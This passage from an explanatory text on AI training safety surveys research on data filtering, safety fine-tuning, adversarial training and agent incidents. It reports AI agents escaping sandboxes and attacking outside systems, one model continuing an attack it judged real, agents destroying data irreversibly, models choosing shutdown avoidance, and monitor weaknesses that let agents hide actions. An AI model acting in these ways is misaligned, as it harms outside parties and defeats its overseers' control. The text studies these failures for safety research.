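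They gave the models ordinary safety training and then some further training on maths problems. The maths had nothing to do with safety, but further training of any kind can weaken what a model has learned about refusing harmful requests. Finally, they measured how many harmful requests each model complied with:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
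| Only the text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text from the training data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to harmful requests because it had never seen anything like them. But the removed pages also contained a lot of other information, so the model may just have been worse at understanding requests.

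Rewriting the harmful pages did have this effect. Another language model turned each page into text explaining what was wrong with it. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was cruel. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

The warning tags work a little like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues. The team inserted a special tag at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to expect the tag near harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, the program repeatedly discards the half of its candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow. The fear model could learn only after catastrophes had happened in simulation, whereas this one learned from existing passages.

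*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, varied when such data was introduced and found a benefit from adding it at the start or after the first 20% of pretraining.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) raises some doubt about how robust these models are. It reports attacks on models from *Safety Pretraining*. Variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a series of bad examples also got past the models' safety training.

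### Models that never read the dangerous facts

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with the narrower goal of keeping a model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and used harmless but related biology questions to measure what the models had learned.

The strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer choices. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

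It was also hard to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, while a few hundred steps are usually enough to remove safeguards added in post-training. However, the filter's list of terms came from the same collection of papers that the team later used for these attacks, so a filter written without knowledge of the test might work less well.

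But when O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the models trained on filtered data answered well. A model with a search tool could therefore find the missing facts and use them. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the abstract, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

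This kind of filtering protects against people who want to do harm and need instructions. A dosing assistant, however, is dangerous if it can't identify a lethal dose. Filtering out a pharmacology textbook's sentence about lethal doses would make the assistant less useful to a poisoner, but more dangerous to the patients of a doctor who relies on it.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

If some exposure to harmful text helps, a developer might add more of it, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained each mixture twice.

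The models that had read more 4chan were ruder at first but easier to correct. These are toxicity scores from 0 to 100, as rated by a program, for a model trained on clean text and one with 10% toxic text:

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
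| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

*Steering* changes the numbers inside the network while it is writing. Researchers first find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to toxicity, then push the network's state the other way. This works badly if the direction overlaps with something useful. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a feature $i$ as

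$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the overlap between toxicity and, say, medical vocabulary is 0.8, pushing the state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for medical vocabulary. In a very small test network, a feature that was rare in the training data had a high overlap with others, which fell as the researchers added examples. A model that has read little toxic text may therefore have no separate representation of toxicity to push against.

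The effect has limits. Above 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again, and fine-tuning on good answers brought only a small gain. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-text model's general command of language more than the clean model's. Weak steering did almost no damage, so its result is the most convincing. In a test with 200 adversarial prompts, 46% succeeded against the steered clean model and 38.5% against the steered toxic-text model, but with so few prompts the difference may be due to chance.

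O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own result, though they call it speculation. A model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, from almost anywhere in its training data, and it may have to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. A precise scientific fact, by contrast, appears in only a few documents, so a filter can remove it. This explanation fits all three studies.

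The models in these studies learned from toxic posts that people had already written, so none of the findings mean that a learner must cause harm to learn to avoid it.

### Newer evidence on what models should read

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether stories about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly. Their models were the same size as those of O'Brien and colleagues. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding being shut down. A model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%.

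The team based these documents on the test questions, so the 9% could partly reflect familiarity. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on other questions for which they had written no documents. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with the good examples was still at 9%, while the unfiltered one was at 34%. As in *Safety Pretraining*, adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

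Tice and colleagues also found a result that partly resembles the one with 4chan. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI at first chose misaligned actions more often than the unfiltered model (51% of the time), but less often after post-training. They suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct.

Filtering has clearer limits in models that generate images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that such models produced some unsafe images even when their training data contained none, and that further training on only safe images increased the share of unsafe images in every case. One possible reason is that a model can combine harmless parts into a harmful picture. A dosing assistant could similarly combine two drugs that are safe separately but fatal together, even if every text it was trained on was correct.

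Developers often use simpler methods in practice than those in these experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and personal data from its pretraining text and left filters for individual kinds of harm to future work.

### Scoring help and harm separately

Post-training often uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from their preferences to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A single preference has to cover both how helpful and how harmful an answer is. For example, telling someone how much of a painkiller is dangerous might be useful but could also help them hurt themselves, and raters may disagree about which matters more.

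*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one network, the reward model, to predict how helpful people would find an answer, and another, the cost model, to predict how harmful they would find it. The language model then learns to give helpful answers while keeping average predicted harm below a limit. This is constrained optimisation, with the Lagrangian method adjusting the weight of the harm penalty during training. Because the limit applies to the average, individual answers can still be harmful.

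The main difference from a hospital is that harmful answers need not reach anyone. The language model has to write them for the cost model to score, but the scoring doesn't require a person to read them. People do read some, because the cost model learns from human judgments. Suppose a model writes 100,000 answers during training, 2% of them are harmful, and raters see one answer in twenty. The raters would read about 100 harmful answers. An insult or a false claim probably does a trained rater little harm, but reading many violent or abusive texts may well be distressing. This kind of training therefore greatly reduces harmful trials but may not eliminate them.

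The cost model also can't detect harm that the raters missed. If an answer confidently recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug, a rater without medical training might mark it as harmless. The language model would then learn to treat such answers as acceptable, and nobody would notice during training.

Beam's developers separated the two aims differently. They trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both.

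### Failures on paper

An imaginary patient can't be harmed, so a learner can safely make its mistakes on imaginary patients first. This is the idea behind one form of *adversarial training*. Before each real patient, it works like this:

1. An adversary, which can be a person or a program, invents a patient, and the learner decides on a treatment.
2. A judge reads the case and says whether the decision was catastrophic.
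3. If it was, the case goes into the learner's training data with a reward of −1, and the process starts again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the learner treats the real patient.

Unlike a mentor answering questions on a ward, the judge can take as long as it needs, because no patient is waiting for treatment. It must assess the decision as well as the outcome, since some patients die whatever a doctor does.

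If the adversary could try every possible patient, a competent learner would make only a limited number of catastrophic mistakes, all of them on hypothetical patients. That search would take too long for any realistic task. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe each patient, there are about $10^{15}$ possible patients, and checking a million per second would take 36 years. In practice, the adversary therefore has to be a program that learns which patients are likely to cause mistakes. If it failed to cause a catastrophic mistake 3,000 times in a row, the rule of three would suggest that the learner makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, but only for the kind of patient that this adversary invents.

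Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those examples. Afterwards, the contractors still found failures but took about twice as long to find each one, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a search tool and 44 instead of 20 without it.

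The injuries in these tests were fictional, so nobody was hurt. Readers can also easily recognise an injury in a story. A doctor might not recognise that a treatment with a new drug would be catastrophic, and the same problem arises with Reddy and colleagues' hypothetical situations. A very capable system could take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a human judge.

### Knowing about a danger and acting anyway

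A language model can cause harm more directly when it controls software tools. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using 144 tasks in which another language model simulated the tools. In one task, a user requests a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient but doesn't say how large.

All 19 of the publicly available models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. One model, with 7 billion parameters, looked up a patient's prescription of 1,000 mg twice a day and raised it to 1,500 mg, a number it had guessed. It could have asked, and its training data almost certainly included the fact that prescribing requires a doctor's decision. Developers had given many of the models safety training, but that training may have taught them mainly to refuse harmful requests,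 and the prescription request was legitimate.

Plaut then trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to act more carefully. He collected 3,888 records of models attempting the tasks. Two other language models scored each record from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, using a written list of risks that the acting model never saw. The four models then trained on pairs of records for the same task, which made them more likely to act as the model had in the better record. For testing, he used tasks and a scorer that he had not used in training.

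After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model asked for the new dose when given the metformin request. Its safety score on this task rose from 1 to 3, while its helpfulness score fell from 3 to 2. It learned to ask a person without any patient receiving a wrong dose. What it learned about harm came from the list of risks and the scoring models.

Plaut next trained the safer models to be helpful, expecting this to undo the safety training. He measured how much of it survived as

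$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is safety training only, $H$ is helpfulness training only, and $S,H$ is safety training followed by helpfulness training. If the safety scores for $H$ and $S$ were 1.4 and 2.4, for example, a persistence of 84% would mean a score of 2.24 after both. The average was in fact 84%, with individual models between 64% and 105%. In the opposite order, helpfulness training almost disappeared, with an average persistence of 11% or less.

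This is encouraging, and it differs from *Safety Pretraining*, where maths training made models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. The results are compatible because Plaut's concerns handling good requests carefully, while that of *Safety Pretraining* concerns refusing bad ones. Plaut also mentions a less encouraging explanation, that his helpfulness training may not have worked very well in general. He doubts this but has not ruled it out. He used only one set of tasks and one training method, and none of the four models was close to the best available.

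The training also did not produce models that were both safe and helpful. Across all the versions he trained, helpfulness fell as safety rose, even when he trained for both at once. The data did contain examples of a better strategy from GPT-5.1, which scored about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness, often by looking things up before acting. A hospital might accept an assistant that asks more questions than necessary, but someone would have to answer them, as the mentors do in the proofs.

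### Learning a rule that nobody has written down

Written knowledge covers only dangers that someone has noticed. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested a language model in five small grid worlds, where it moved around to earn points. Each world contained a danger that the instructions did not mention. In one, an item worth 5 points made most of the model's later moves random, but the instructions called it only an "item".

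His method, EPO-Safe, doesn't change the model itself. The model plans its moves, and a monitor then reports which of them were dangerous, without saying why. After three attempts, the model reviews what happened and writes itself a short list of rules, which it follows in the next three. The published results for one run with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how many warnings this took:

| Hidden danger | Warnings in first 3 attempts | Warnings in next 6 |
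|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | 2 | 0 |
| Pressing a button that disables an interruption | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing a forbidden square, even when unsupervised | 3 | 0 |
| Going round a track the wrong way | 0 | 0 |
| Picking up the item that makes moves random | 3 | 0 |

The model therefore received 11 warnings in its first 15 attempts and none in the next 30. But with different random seeds, the same model still received up to three warnings in its last three attempts in the box world, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, received up to 26 on the racetrack.

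Eleven is very few for a learner that gets so little information. The model's pretrained knowledge helped it turn the warnings into general rules, such as that approaching a box from the north is dangerous but approaching it from the west is safe. An untrained network would probably have needed many more attempts to learn such rules. But each warning came after the dangerous move. In the box world, the model twice made a move it could not undo before it learned not to, which in a medical setting could have meant two fatal doses.

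Gallego compared this with a model that reviewed only its points. On the racetrack, that model started out going the right way but was going the wrong way within two rounds, and it made 45 dangerous moves in its last three attempts. He concludes that a model needs separate information about safety. However, after every attempt the program reported to this model that there had been no safety warnings, even when it had made dangerous moves. This probably exaggerates the effect, because false reassurance is worse than no information.

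False alarms mattered less. When the monitor also raised an alarm on half of all safe moves, the average safety score fell by 15%, although it fell by 59% in the world with the forbidden square. Gallego did not test missed or delayed warnings, but he suspects missed warnings would be a bigger problem than false alarms.

He also tested five office tasks with hidden dangers of the same kind. In one, the model had to update a database and could replace its structure in a single step. The instructions described this as faster and did not mention that it would destroy data. Models without warnings replaced the structure in nearly every attempt, although their training data must have included a lot of advice to be careful about overwriting databases. With warnings, both models had stopped replacing it by the third round.

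In principle, these warnings could come earlier, because Gallego's models write out their whole plan before the first move. A monitor that recognised a dangerous plan could reject it before the model acted, as the overseer did in the Atari experiments. The monitor could do this in the grid worlds because Gallego had programmed the dangers himself, but with a new drug it would have to recognise a danger that nobody has discovered yet.

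## Observations of real training runs

The models in Gallego's grid worlds could not damage anything outside a small program. By 2026, developers were training and testing far more capable models as *agents*, which run commands, write software and browse the web to complete a task. An agent normally practises inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to stop it from affecting other people's systems. Several sandboxes failed that year, and some of the agents' actions affected outsiders.

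### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their sandbox and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot.

Neither event is a clear example of a harmful trial. The July agents did harm, but they did it during a test, which normally measures a model without changing it. The September agent was in training, but there is no report that its queries harmed anyone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, adds that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Kahn describes these agents as under test and doesn't say whether any were also learning.

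Anthropic, a competing developer, found three similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. It had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One older model continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The newer model's own behaviour limited the damage after the barrier had failed. This is encouraging, but it is a single case reported by the developer itself.

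### Two pauses and a restart

OpenAI first slowed down after the July attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and said that the new security standards had been very costly and had caused delays.

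OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, so staff could interrupt an attack that takes days but not prevent a deletion that takes a second. The Blocker in the Atari experiments, by contrast, stopped each dangerous move before it happened.

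The second pause followed the September event, which press reports date differently. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September, while Kahn, who cites OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The earlier date may be a typo for 20 September.

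During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After July, it had cut most of the connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connections. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

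OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The day before the announcement, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

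### Training without the internet

According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the most advanced models now train with no internet access and practise on indexed and saved web content instead. Suppose an agent learning to order supplies for a hospital pharmacy cancels an insulin delivery by mistake. On the live website, a patient might go without insulin, but if the agent is using a saved copy, the mistake has no effect outside the sandbox.

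The learning algorithm can be the same whether the agent trains on the live internet or on copies, and the agent can explore just as recklessly. With copies, it still takes actions that would be harmful on the live internet, but the world is protected as long as the copies stay separate from it.

If the agent attempts 10,000 such actions during training, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of reaching a real system, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. But the attempts are not independent if reaching a real system helps the agent score well. Training would then reinforce whatever worked, as it did when the Road Runner learner found the one kind of death that the Blocker failed to block. A more capable agent may also find weaknesses that its developers have missed.

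OpenAI also trains its models against unauthorised actions. However, its reasons for barring access to the live internet included the current state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), along with the limits of monitoring and internet security. So OpenAI does not yet trust its training methods to keep an exploring model harmless there.

As with any simulator, the learner practises in a world that differs from the live one. A saved page may not respond to a form if nobody submitted that form when the copy was made, and nobody answers an email sent from inside the sandbox. An agent could therefore learn that a "delete" button does nothing.

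Saved copies also remove the evidence of harm. In a copy, no pharmacist calls about the missing insulin, so the agent learns that cancelling the order was a mistake only if the developers' scoring program penalises it. An agent that has practised only on copies might even mistake the live internet for another copy. Anthropic's models had been given a false description of their surroundings, and at least one attacked a system that it recognised as probably real. OpenAI intends to keep models in training off the internet until it has adequate safeguards, which delays the first live trial but does not remove the need for one.

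### Counting incidents without counting runs

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. These companies have little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but they decide what to look for and what to publish. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which a model used tools, so some incidents may not have triggered an alert. Outsiders have sometimes added to the record. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

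The reports also don't give the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong, so the rate of incidents is unknown. A hundred incidents would be a rate of 1 in 10,000 if there were a million runs, but 1 in 10 million if there were a billion. The 100 organisations can't be used as a count of incidents, because one agent may have reached several organisations, and several agents may have reached the same one. The disclosures show that agents can do harm outside the laboratory before their release, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more often in training than in testing.

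### An audit of 2,518 agent runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) do report the total number of runs they examined, so the share with detected unsafe actions can be calculated. They studied 2,518 recorded runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They used a keyword search and a language model judge to look for unsafe actions, including in runs where the agent had completed its task.

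The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, or about one for every 39 runs. It rated all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common types were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run, an agent that ran out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still recorded the task as solved.

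These rates are uncertain because two judges disagreed about how common such actions were. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 successful runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The paper is also a preprint, and some of its results are still placeholders. The description of the unsafe actions is more reliable than the count because it changed little between judges.

The runs were benchmark tasks, not training, and many took place in sandboxed terminals, so the lost files were presumably test files. The runs still matter for training because reinforcement learning for such agents mostly rewards the final outcome. If a solved task gets 1 and an unsolved one 0, the agent that deleted the experiment gets the same reward as one that freed the space by removing temporary files. Training on that reward would make both ways of finding space more likely. A reward for each step could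 distinguish them, but only if the scoring method can detect the danger. Human-checked labels marked 54% of the flagged actions as correct steps because they recorded whether a step hurt the task, not whether it was safe.

The 97% figure is also relevant to the proofs about mentors, in which the learner must recognise a case as unfamiliar to ask the mentor about it. An agent that deletes a directory without mentioning any risk probably would not have asked first. Its developers could make it ask before every deletion, even when it sees no reason to.

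### Saving irreversible actions for last

A rule of that kind appears in Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook subtitled "What Broke & Why". It concerns agents that operate websites, and sets out what such an agent may do at each stage of its development:

| Stage | Where the agent acts or learns | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
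|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | Recorded runs | No | No |
| Learning from preferred and rejected actions | Records | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or imitation website | No | No |
| Final testing | Dry run, with no real effects | No | Possibly |
| Use in production | Live website | Only within set limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

Verma gives this rule because exploration includes actions the designers did not anticipate. An agent exploring on a live website could press a real "delete" button thousands of times overnight. The rule therefore keeps reinforcement learning, the stage with the most exploration, away from anything that can't be undone. Verma bases this advice on experience, and the book reports no experiment that compares harm with and without the rule.

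Under the rule, the dosing assistant would practise on simulated patients, then make recommendations that nobody follows, and finally treat real patients with a doctor approving each risky dose. If the sandbox contains the model's actions, training involves no harmful trials. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be in sandboxes, so a developer could follow the rule in good faith and still cause harm. The model would also take its first real irreversible action in production, where safety depends on the limits and on the person who approves the action.

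### The safety driver in Tempe

How far a person can provide that safety depends partly on whether the system waits for them. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was on a road test, not a reinforcement learning run, so the death was not a harmful trial in the sense used here. But the crash shows what can happen when developers rely on a person to catch the mistakes of a system under development.

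The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was a little over 110 metres away. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

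The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate safety assessment and poor supervision of its operators. About five months earlier, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could check on operators afterwards with a camera in the car, but rarely did. The investigators also criticised the lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Improving the machine can make this worse, because the supervisor then sees fewer mistakes. Saunders and colleagues' overseer had an easier job, because the game was slowed down and the learner made mistakes often.

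The car kept moving unless the operator stopped it, but an agent under Verma's rule takes a risky action only after a person approves it. If that person is looking at a phone, the agent waits. Waiting is much safer when the action is deleting a database or giving a new drug, where a delay of several minutes usually does little damage. But a car can't wait for approval before every turn of the wheel, nor can a program that adjusts a patient's blood pressure from minute to minute. Even when the agent can wait, a complacent person may approve actions without checking them.
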